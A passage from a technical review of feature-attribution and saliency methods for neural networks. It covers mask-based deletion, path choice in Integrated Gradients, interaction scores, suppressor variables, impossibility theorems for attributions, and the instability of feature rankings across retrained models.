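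Deletion methods can still change the network's output by adding artefacts instead of removing evidence. In one picture, an unrestricted search added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it put sharp artefacts in the sky instead of deleting the target object, a pole. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi used a coarse 28 × 28 mask, penalised abrupt changes in it and shifted it randomly by a few pixels. Blurring pixels also produced fewer artefacts than replacing them with constant colours or noise. The resulting maps are less detailed, and they were poor for very small objects.

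Fong and Vedaldi then drew a box around the highlighted area and blurred everything inside it. On average, their method needed smaller boxes than the rival methods to reduce the class score by 80 to 99 per cent. This test favours masks because the search for a mask optimises almost the same thing. Their transfer test is more convincing because they changed how pixels were deleted. They simplified the masks and applied them to 5,000 images, and the class scores dropped quickly even when they replaced pixels with constant colours or noise instead of the blur used in the search.

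The penalty λ makes the area of the mask somewhat arbitrary. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) fixes the area in advance and finds the smooth mask of that area that maximises the model's output. Repeating this for different areas gives the smallest mask that reaches a chosen output level.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by averaging gradients along a straight line, while many newer methods use paths that are not straight. Guided Integrated Gradients, for example, first changes the features with small gradients. Sarpong and Commey note that this method preserves completeness but may give different scores to features that play identical roles in the model.

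*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) shows that the path from the baseline x′ to the input x affects the attributions only if features interact. If f is a sum of separate functions gᵢ(xᵢ), feature i gets gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ) on every path, even if gᵢ is nonlinear. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the straight line gives attributions of (½, ½), while a path that raises x₁ to 1 before changing x₂ gives (0, 1). Both add up to 1 because changing the path only changes how the total is divided between features.

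Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, choose a path that avoids regions with large gradients. They want to prevent large positive and negative scores from cancelling, so they require the absolute scores to add up to the absolute change in the model score:

Σ|φᵢ| = |f(x) − f(x′)|

They say that their paths guarantee this, but no path can do so for every model. For f = x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, every path gives (1, −1). The absolute scores add up to 2, but the model's output doesn't change. Still, their method did better than the alternatives on two removal tests with photographs and a ConvNext network. It needs an extra step to find a path, which for images means solving an optimisation problem.

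Kavak and Wachinger compared curved paths produced by image generators with straight paths between the same endpoints, using three image datasets and two networks. Straight paths did better than paths from a diffusion model in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in three. Against paths from a second generator, they did better in ten and worse in 13, and the rest showed no detectable difference.

Changing the baseline helped much more than using curved paths. In one test, Kavak and Wachinger removed each map's top-ranked pixels step by step and recorded the class probability, where a lower average is better. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.26 with a black baseline and 0.13 with one random-noise baseline, using the same amount of computation. Averaging over 16 noise baselines lowered this to 0.09 but required 16 times as many gradients. This version ranked first of 15 methods on seven of nine measures.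 On this evidence, extra computing time is better used for more baselines than for curved paths, though a new baseline also changes what the scores measure.

### Scoring combinations of features

No path or mask gives a separate score for a joint effect. Interaction methods do, and the simplest compares four model scores. With a set T of other features present, the interaction of i and j is

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

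The Shapley interaction index averages this over all sets T, with weights that depend on the size of the set. The Banzhaf index weights every set equally.

Integrated Hessians, introduced by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, applies Integrated Gradients to its own scores. It asks how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

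This formula applies when i ≠ j. Each feature also has a score Γᵢᵢ for its main effect, and all the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Both methods distinguish the three models from the previous section that had the same map, (0.5, 0.5), at (1, 1):

| Model | Shapley interaction | Integrated Hessians, Γ₁₂ |
|---|---|---|
| min(x₁ + x₂, 1) | −1 | −0.17 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 0.25 |

A negative interaction means the features are partly redundant, and a positive one means their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Integrated Hessians gives smaller interaction values because it also assigns part of the joint effect to the main effects. For x₁x₂, each main effect is 0.25, although neither feature has any effect alone.

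Obtaining the value of −0.17 requires smoothing min(x₁ + x₂, 1). The function is piecewise linear, so a direct calculation would give 0. Janizek and colleagues use the same softplus replacement as Dombrowski and colleagues, without retraining. When Mehrpanah and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to chance, so users should check that the smoothed network still makes the same predictions as the original.

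Janizek and colleagues tested their method, Integrated Hessians, on simulated data with 10 features and 20 known pairwise interactions. It found the strongest pairs sooner than three of the four other methods. According to the main text, it also beat the fourth, a sampled Shapley index, but a figure caption lists that index as an exception. Integrated Hessians was much faster than the index, which would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours to compute for 1,000 inputs with 500 features.

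### Interactions in long texts

A text with 1,000 words has almost 500,000 pairs of words and far more groups of three or more. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) avoids checking them all by assuming that only a few matter. It masks carefully chosen sets of words, runs the model on each altered text, and uses an error-correcting code to identify the important groups from the results. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative.

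SPEX produces a simplified model that predicts the original model's output for any set of masked words. On 10,000 new random masks per text, its predictions were up to 20 per cent more faithful than those of methods that score words separately. But it needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features, and can fail if many interactions matter.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold. The researchers found that important groups of words usually contain smaller important groups. Decision trees learn this kind of structure well, so the researchers fitted trees to the results of the masked runs and read the interactions from the trees. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's predictions were about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than those of a linear model fitted to the same masks. The linear model stopped improving as the researchers added masks, which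 suggests that it was limited by missing interactions rather than by too little data.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that extracts interactions from trees faster and can correct the trees' errors. Its estimates had lower errors than those of earlier methods across 54 datasets, and it scales to more than 1,000 features. The paper recommends the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, since it can otherwise add more noise than it removes. Most tests measure how accurately the method estimates an interaction index, not whether the index is a good explanation. The paper also tests faithfulness on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by inserting and deleting the highlighted parts, and the method did better than two alternatives.

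Interactions also matter for features inside language models. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) covers 18 combinations of model and behaviour in Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. Predictions of how the models would rank new combinations of features captured substantially more structure when they included scores for pairs of features as well as single features.

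These are the clearest gains in faithfulness among the nonlinear methods, because the researchers tested predictions on combinations they had not used for fitting. However, the language-model tests use masked texts, which can differ from the text the model was trained on. The output is also harder to read than a heatmap, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through a list of interactions by hand can be slow.

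## Which highlighted features are genuine drivers of a prediction?

Recomputed gradients, masks and interaction scores can describe a model more accurately than a single gradient does, but they don't settle which highlighted features drive the prediction. That depends on what counts as a driver, and there are at least four criteria in use:

- Sensitivity: the model score responds to a small change in the feature.
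- Necessity: removing the feature lowers the model score.
- Sufficiency: the feature alone sustains the model score, without the others.
- Association: the feature is statistically related to the target, the real-world quantity that the model learned to predict.

Sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency are properties of the model at a given input. The gradient measures sensitivity, and occlusion measures necessity. Fong and Vedaldi look for sufficient features by searching for the smallest region that keeps the class probability high. Association is a property of the data, so one can test for it without a model.

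A feature can meet any one of these criteria and fail others:

| Feature | Sensitive? | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Associated with the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ in min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1) | no | no | yes | depends on the data |
| x₁ in x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | yes | yes | no | depends on the data |
| A copy of a useful feature that the model ignores | no | no | no | yes |

In the most disputed case, the opposite of the ignored copy, the model uses a feature that has no association with the target.

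### A suppressor variable, worked by hand

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example with two features:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = s

Here s is the signal that the model should recover, and d is a disturbance unrelated to s. x₂ contains only d, so it is useless for predicting s on its own. But the model can recover s exactly by subtracting x₂ from x₁. A feature that helps in this way is called a suppressor variable.

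*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical version. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs by sex. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex influences the prediction may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

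With s = 1 and d = 2, the input is (3, 2) and the model score is 1. The gradient is (1, −1), so Gradient×Input gives (3, −2), as do Occlusion and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. These methods therefore give x₂ an attribution twice the size of the output, although x₂ alone carries no information about s.

The signs are no easier to interpret. If d is −2 instead, the input is (−1, −2), the model score is still 1, and Gradient×Input gives (−1, 2). The map now shows the uninformative feature as evidence for the prediction and the informative feature as evidence against it. Both maps satisfy completeness and describe the model correctly.

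"A change in x₂" can mean two things here. Changing only the recorded value of x₂ from 2 to 3 lowers the score from 1 to 0. But if the disturbance itself rises from 2 to 3, both features rise, to (4, 3), and the score stays at 1. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use an equivalent example to question whether such a model "uses" x₂, since its output is statistically independent of x₂.

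### Replacing weights with covariances

Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models in a 2014 paper on brain imaging. They replace each feature's weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

If s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1, the calculation for the example is

a₁ = Cov(s + d, s) = 1

a₂ = Cov(d, s) = 0

The weights (1, −1) become the covariances (1, 0), so the suppressor's value is now zero. The weights are used to extract the signal from the features, while each covariance measures how strongly the signal appears in that feature. The covariances for all features are given by a = Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and w is the vector of weights.

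Brain imaging studies now regularly use the remedy. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to models that predict behaviour from connections between brain regions. *Translating phenotypic prediction models from big to small anatomical MRI data* applies it to predictions built on a neural network, by computing the covariance between each point in the brain scan and the prediction.

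However, these scores no longer show which features the model uses. For example, a third feature, x₃ = s, that the model ignores would have a weight of 0, but its covariance with the output would be 1, the same as for x₁. The scores are also the same for every input, so they cannot explain what was unusual about one case. Covariance captures only linear relations, which is why Gjølbye and colleagues developed a local version for nonlinear models.

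### Which methods credit suppressors?

In their 2021 benchmark, Wilming and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 100 synthetic datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class affected only two patches, in the upper left and lower left. A disturbance unrelated to the class affected the upper left and the upper right. The right half therefore contained no information about the class, but a classifier could use the upper right to remove the disturbance from the upper left.

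The researchers scored each method on how well it ranked the class-related pixels above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the signal was strong enough for near-perfect classification, the covariance remedy scored close to 1. LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the rise in error, stayed at about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. LRP and permutation importance assigned much more importance to the upper right, which held only the disturbance, than to the lower left, which held only the signal.

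These scores measure agreement with one criterion, association. A perfect description of what the classifier computes would score lower for including the upper right. The benchmark therefore shows that the methods assign importance to suppressors, but not that they misdescribe the model. Wilming and colleagues say that their figures may not hold in other domains.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores for a two-feature problem in which the noise in the features is only partly correlated. The best linear classifier then has weights in the ratio

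w₂ / w₁ = −c · σ₁/σ₂

where c is the correlation of the noise and σ₁ and σ₂ are its standard deviations in the two features. If c is 0.8 and the noise in x₁ is three times as large as in x₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative feature. Keeping only the top-ranked features would therefore not remove the suppressor.

The gradient, LIME, LRP, SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise was correlated. The printed formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared inputs, which is wrong for a linear model, but the correct score is also non-zero unless x₂ equals its baseline. Counterfactual explanations, which are the smallest input changes that would flip the prediction, also changed x₂. The covariance remedy gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero, as did two methods based on the average model score among inputs with the same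 value of a feature.

Wilming and colleagues attribute these zeros to the use of correlations in the training data. But using those correlations isn't always enough. The version of SHAP that fills in missing features with values typical of the known ones still credits the suppressor. In the example with s = 1 and d = 2, suppose s and d are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The value function is then:

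- 0 with no features known
- 1.5 with only x₁ known, since on average half of x₁ is signal
- 0 with only x₂ known
- 1 with both known

Averaging over the two possible orders gives x₁ a score of ½ · (1.5 + 1) = 1.25 and x₂ a score of ½ · (0 + 1 − 1.5) = −0.25. The suppressor x₂ has a nonzero score because, although it carries no information about s by itself, it corrects the estimate from 1.5 to 1 once x₁ is known.

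### Should an explanation credit a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues propose that, for most purposes people have in mind, a saliency method should give a feature a significant non-zero score only if the feature is associated with the target. The method may still give a score of zero to an associated feature that the model ignores.

Haufe and colleagues argue that people who read saliency maps assume a highlighted feature is related to the target, which standard methods don't guarantee. A radiologist who sees a map highlight tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a model that is working well. A biologist looking for disease genes may follow up a gene that only helps the model cancel noise. They add that inspecting the model can't fix this, because the same weights have different meanings in different data. If x₁ and x₂ were independent, the weights (1, −1) would combine two separate pieces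 of evidence instead of cancelling noise.

The reply is that the model does use x₂, so an explanation of the model should show it. The best linear estimate of s from x₁ alone has an error variance of 0.5, compared with zero when x₂ is also available. If the instrument that records x₂ breaks and returns 0, the existing model is wrong by d on every input. A map that assigns x₂ a value of zero would hide this weakness. The medical model would have a similar problem at a hospital that recorded patients' sex unreliably.

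In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend this position for most, but not all, uses of explanation methods. They compared two versions of Shapley values on a linear model that predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. The version that ignores correlations between features gave a score of zero to body mass index, which the model did not use. The version that respects correlations gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features that the model did use. Chen and colleagues regard the first version as true to the model and the second as true to the data.

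This choice differs slightly from the one Haufe and colleagues pose. As the calculation above shows, the version that is true to the data can credit a suppressor. It can also credit features that the model does not use. Requiring an association with the target would rule out the suppressor but not the unused features.

The association requirement also excludes too much if applied to one feature at a time. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. The coins together determine the target, but each coin alone is independent of it, so neither could count as important under the strict definition. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that in some nonlinear tasks the information lies only in the dependencies between features. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) widens the requirement to include features that are associated with the target "by construction", but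 that helps only when someone knows how the data were generated.

Crediting suppressors is easier to justify when the map is meant to describe the model, because leaving out x₂ would make the map inaccurate. The objection by Haufe and colleagues applies most strongly to the usual reading of the map. Reporting x₂'s association with the target next to its attribution is better than deleting it. A feature with a large attribution but no association may be a suppressor or, as with the coins, part of an interaction. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only features that have both, which makes the list cleaner but no longer alerts readers to possible suppressors and interactions.

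### Model and brain in disagreement

Faithfulness to a model and fit with outside evidence can also diverge without suppressors. *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2022) found this in brain imaging. The published version, *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2023), added another source of outside evidence.

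The researchers trained convolutional networks on scans from three experiments, with 44, 44 and 58 participants. The networks had to identify what a person was doing or experiencing, such as moving the tongue, looking at faces or feeling heat. Average accuracy on new participants ranged from 78 to 96 per cent. The researchers compared nine saliency methods in two ways.

To test fit with outside evidence, they compared the maps with a standard statistical analysis of the same scans, which tests each point in the brain separately. In the published version, they also compared the maps with a meta-analysis tool that draws on 13,459 brain-imaging publications. To test faithfulness, they set the highest-scoring points to zero and counted how many it took for the network's accuracy to fall to chance.

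| Methods | Fit with outside evidence | Faithfulness on the removal test |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | better | worse |
| Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP, LRP | worse | better |

No method did well on both faithfulness and agreement with the standard analysis. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to redundancy: neighbouring points in the brain have similar activity, so a network may need only a few points from a large active region. A faithful map would show only those points, while the standard analysis is meant to find the whole region. For images of faces, for example, the standard analysis found several active areas besides the one best known for responding to faces, and most of the more faithful methods left them out.

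The explanation is plausible, and the ignored copy in the table of criteria shows that such a gap can arise even with perfect maps. The removal test is weaker evidence about which methods are faithful. Its results split between methods that measure slopes and methods that measure amounts, and setting points to zero favors methods that measure amounts from zero. Han and colleagues found the same advantage in their life expectancy experiment. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps also used absolute values, so they could rank a point highly because its activity counted against the correct answer, and removing such a point may help the network.

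Thomas and colleagues recommend DeepLIFT SHAP, DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients for understanding the network, and the gradient or guided backpropagation for studying the brain. The second recommendation is based on how closely a method's maps resemble the results of the standard analysis. But researchers would mainly want a network to find patterns that the standard analysis misses, and a map that showed such patterns would score worse. Thomas and colleagues also advise comparing any map with standard analyses and asking whether a simpler model would do.

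### Matching the criterion to the use

Someone debugging a model needs to know which features it responds to, whether or not they make sense. The relevant criteria are sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency, and the answer should include suppressors. Wilming and colleagues accept that influence on the output can be useful for debugging, but insist that the analysis include the data. Checking whether a surprising feature is associated with the target then helps to decide what to do about it. A model that relies on a hospital's watermark because it correlates with the diagnosis may fail at other hospitals. Removing the background of a photograph, however, could make a model worse if it uses the background to correct for lighting.

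Auditing for discrimination needs both kinds of evidence. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may be using it to predict performance or to remove differences between the sexes from another feature. A model can also depend on a protected attribute that its developers left out, through features that correlate with it. Chen and colleagues note that Shapley values that account for correlations between features can reveal this dependence, though a simple correlation analysis can too.

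If the goal is to learn about the world, highlighted features should at least be associated with the outcome. Chen and colleagues tested this with gene activity in patients with leukaemia. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by Shapley values that respect correlations recovered more of the 40 than ranking by the version that ignores them. The version that ignores correlations did better when applied to a different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, so part of the problem was the choice of model. Spreading credit also raises the rank of genes that merely correlate with the true ones, which is acceptable in a list of candidates for experiments but not as a finding about causes.

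*ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance from the data and the model's predictions, without access to the model itself. Its scores may be useful for studying the data, but they cannot show whether the model uses a feature or a close correlate of it.

Advising a person is the hardest use, because both the model's output and the real outcome may need to change. An applicant who wants a loan needs to change the output, so the model's own behaviour matters. Chen and colleagues took loan data from a lending site and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when features were ranked by Shapley values that ignore correlations than by those that respect them. This was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model, a Shapley value that ignores correlations is exactly how much the output falls when the feature moves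 to its average.

The experiment also assumes that an applicant can change one feature while the others stay fixed. In the suppressor example, a real change in the disturbance would shift x₁ and x₂ together and leave the output unchanged. Advice to change x₂ would work only for an applicant who could alter its recorded value without changing what it measures.

A patient usually wants to change the outcome itself, and none of the four criteria shows how to do that. A symptom can meet all four (sensitivity, necessity, sufficiency and association with the disease), but suppressing it may leave the disease untouched. Haufe and colleagues cite work showing that recommending the best action generally requires full knowledge of the causal relations behind the data, which observational data alone cannot provide. A saliency map can suggest which treatments to test, but a doctor would need evidence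 from outside the model before recommending one.

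## What can be inferred from an attribution score?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods, we cannot safely infer from a positive score for income that a higher income would raise the model's output, or from a score near zero that a feature makes no difference. Many people make both inferences. The paper cites researchers who studied cancer trials and concluded from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

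### Four models of one feature

Suppose two models each take a single feature, with baseline 0 and input 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. Integrated Gradients gets the same result by averaging the slope along the path. Model B's slope is 2 for the first three quarters of the path and −2 for the last quarter, so its average is 0.75 · 2 + 0.25 · (−2) = 1.

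Two more models complete the picture:

| Model | f(x) | f(0) | f(1) | Complete attribution | Gradient at x = 1 | f(1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | min(2x, 3 − 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| C | max(x, 3 − 3x) | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| D | max(1 − 2x, 2x − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |

Increasing the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises model A's output and lowers model B's, although the feature has an attribution of 1 in both. Models A and C are identical when the feature is at least 0.75, yet their attributions have opposite signs. In model D the feature has an attribution of zero, but the output changes twice as fast as in A.

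### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. Suppose the null hypothesis is that raising a feature raises the model score, and the alternative is that raising it lowers the score. The user sees only the attribution and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis, possibly with the help of a coin toss. Two numbers measure how good the decision rule is:

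- Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true.
- Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true.

Both are worst-case figures, calculated for the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the map and rejects 30 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Any such guesser gets a total of 1. The theorem states that no decision rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

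specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Models A and B have equal attributions, so the user must reject with the same probability r in both cases. The specificity is then at most 1 − r because of A, and the sensitivity is at most r because of B. The rest of the proof shows that such a pair exists for any two local behaviours. To construct the pair, one can continue each model with a straight line outside the neighbourhood of the input and choose its slope so that the average output over the baseline gives the desired attribution.

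"Linear" here means only that if a model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature must get the attribution that its own function would get alone. This property extends the one-feature construction to models with any number of features.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood, as a black image normally does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which moderately sized networks of rectified linear units can do. The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues guarantees a bad fit only in some neighbourhood, whereas this failure occurs right around the input.

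Giving up completeness is one way to avoid the theorem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues for giving it up for a different reason, that it is overly restrictive, and keeps only linearity. But a method can still be uninformative even if the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Is the worst case typical?

Trained networks are not chosen to make attributions fail, so a worst-case theorem may have little bearing on everyday use. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider an average case, in which f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that a complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. For example, with n = 2 and a baseline equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ 31 per cent of the time.

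However, the proof assumes that the baseline averages zero, a condition missing from the stated result. If the baseline is always 0.8, the attribution becomes 0.36a − 0.2 and the error rate drops to about 2 per cent. The baseline can therefore greatly affect how often the sign is misleading.

Their experiments are closer to practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three were the image collections MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For 20 test examples per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and ran the network at 20 points. On images they did this for a sample of 10 pixels. The runs gave them the right answers to two questions:

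- Does the output tend to be higher when the feature goes up than when it goes down?
- Does the output vary unusually strongly with the feature, by more than in 80 per cent of comparison cases?

Bilodeau and colleagues then tried to answer the questions from the attributions alone, using 40 different cut-offs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. Results were similar whether the features moved by as little as 1 per cent or as much as 50 per cent of their range. The results are plotted as curves without a summary number, so the size of the gradient's advantage is hard to estimate.

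Both questions are about local changes, which favours the gradient over methods that measure amounts from a baseline, so its failure on images is more surprising. One possible reason is that the nearest kinks are so close to the input that the gradient holds for less than 1 per cent of a pixel's range. Another is that a single pixel affects the output so little that tiny fluctuations determine the right answer.

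### Asking the model directly

A user who wants to know what the model does at x = 1.1 can run it there, and that one run distinguishes model A from model B. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model until the answer is clear.

They also work out how many runs it takes to detect whether the output changes anywhere in a range. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and we want to detect a change of 0.01 somewhere within 0.05 of the current value. A change that peaks at 0.01 must be visible over a stretch of 0.02, so a run at a random point has a 40 per cent chance of landing in that stretch. Five runs detect the change more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. If the peak is at the edge of the range, half the stretch lies outside, and reaching the same detection rate takes 11 runs. For a question about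 one feature, this takes no more computation than Integrated Gradients.

The number of runs needed rises sharply when many features change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs, based on a chance of 0.4¹⁰ per run. Their calculation overlooks peaks at the edge of the range. The worst case is a peak in a corner, where the chance falls to 0.2¹⁰ and 90 per cent sensitivity requires about 22 million runs.

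### When a score does support a conclusion

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because dividing a feature's Integrated Gradients attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives its weight.

Complete attributions also correctly describe how a model's output differs between the input and the baseline. In the table, an attribution of 1 means that the outputs of A and B are 1 higher at the input than at the baseline. If features don't interact, a complete and linear method also divides this difference correctly among them. SHAP can therefore help explain why an applicant scored below average, but the same numbers don't show what the applicant should change.

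The gradient is the natural choice for small changes, and in the table its sign is right for all four models. Potyka and colleagues call a method locally qualitatively faithful if slightly raising a feature with a positive score raises the output and slightly lowering it lowers the output, with the reverse for negative scores. For a differentiable model, the gradient always meets this condition, and no method that meets it can give a feature a score with the opposite sign to the gradient. Their quantitative definition is the condition on shrinking errors, which only the gradient meets.

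By these definitions, an attribution of 1 for model B is unfaithful, even though it correctly describes the difference from the baseline. The gradient does best because Potyka and colleagues chose to define faithfulness by small changes. The same choice affects their logistic regression experiment on three datasets, which compared each method's feature ranking with the ranking by weight. The average rank correlation was 1.00 for the gradient and at least 0.97 for LIME, but between −0.07 and 0.27 for SHAP. SHAP measures contributions instead of weights, so this low correlation doesn't show that its scores are wrong.

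How small a change has to be depends on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the gradient can detect local sensitivity perfectly within some small neighbourhood, which suggests that one neighbourhood works for a whole class of models, but their proof picks a neighbourhood for each model separately. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show why this matters in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, it can rule out some pattern of predictions that is still possible given only the prediction being explained.

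For the class of all differentiable functions, the gradient is never informative in this sense. Bending a function in a tiny region around the input can give it any slope there without changing its predictions on the sample. The same is true for the class of functions that stay very close to a straight line but may oscillate around it.

The gradient becomes informative once its size and rate of change have known limits. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of the feature, the linear prediction for a step of size h is off by at most ½βh². A slope of g therefore correctly predicts whether the output rises or falls for steps smaller than 2|g|/β. With a slope of 2 and a β of 10, this holds for steps smaller than 0.4.

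Günther and colleagues find a similar pattern for decision trees, where SHAP is uninformative if the trees can be arbitrarily deep and informative if their depth is limited. SHAP remains uninformative even for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, where it recovers each feature's contribution exactly, because a feature's contribution at one input doesn't constrain its contribution at another. SHAP counts as "informative" if it rules out some behaviour in even a tiny region, so a user still needs an actual number for β, or for the maximum depth, to know how far a conclusion reaches.

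### Correlated features and retrained models

Retraining a model can change its attribution maps, because equally accurate models can rely on different features. In *Signal or noise?*, researchers used the same data but different random seeds to train networks that classify electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. All the networks performed well, but the correlation between their maps averaged only 0.52. This doesn't show that any map is unfaithful, since the networks may compute different functions, but it does make one network's map a weak basis for conclusions about the heart.

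Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. They start from one importance score per feature for the whole model, such as the average size of its SHAP scores, and define the three terms as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
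- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, which has nothing to do with scores adding up.

The proof relies on the Rashomon property: for any two features in a correlated group, the first is more important in some models and the second is more important in others. For example, if two thermometers are in the same room, a model that reads only the left one predicts about as well as one that reads only the right. More generally, if two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping them turns any model into an equally accurate one with their importance scores exchanged. A complete ranking must put one thermometer first, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable gets the order wrong for one of them.

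Taken literally, the definitions make completeness unnecessary. Faithfulness to the first model already requires the left thermometer to come first, and faithfulness to the second requires the right one, so a stable ranking cannot satisfy both. Reporting a tie avoids the conflict only if "faithful" means not contradicting a model, which is weaker than reproducing its order. (The paper also describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.)

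The theorem is simple, so its importance depends on how often rankings flip in practice. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted tree models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Of the 435 feature pairs, 37 per cent changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. That share fell to 23 per cent when they scored every model on the same test set. For small neural networks the figure was 87 per cent. Sampling noise in KernelSHAP explains little of this, because repeating the calculation on a single network made only 11 per cent of pairs unstable.

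### What averaging over models gains and costs

Caraker and colleagues reduce this instability by training many models with different seeds and averaging their importance scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of models. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 between features, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate within correlated groups from 18.7 to 3.7 per cent. Resampling the SHAP calculation for a single model left the rate at 18.8 per cent, because resampling addresses a different source of noise.

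Real data can require averaging far more models. In the breast cancer data, the largest perimeters and areas of cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance. Their order of importance flipped 45 per cent of the time with single models, 45 per cent with averages of 10, and 30 per cent with averages of 25. The reported rate for averages of 50 is zero, but there were only 50 models, so every average of 50 was probably the same. By the paper's formula, reducing the flip rate to 5 per cent would take averages of about 120 models.

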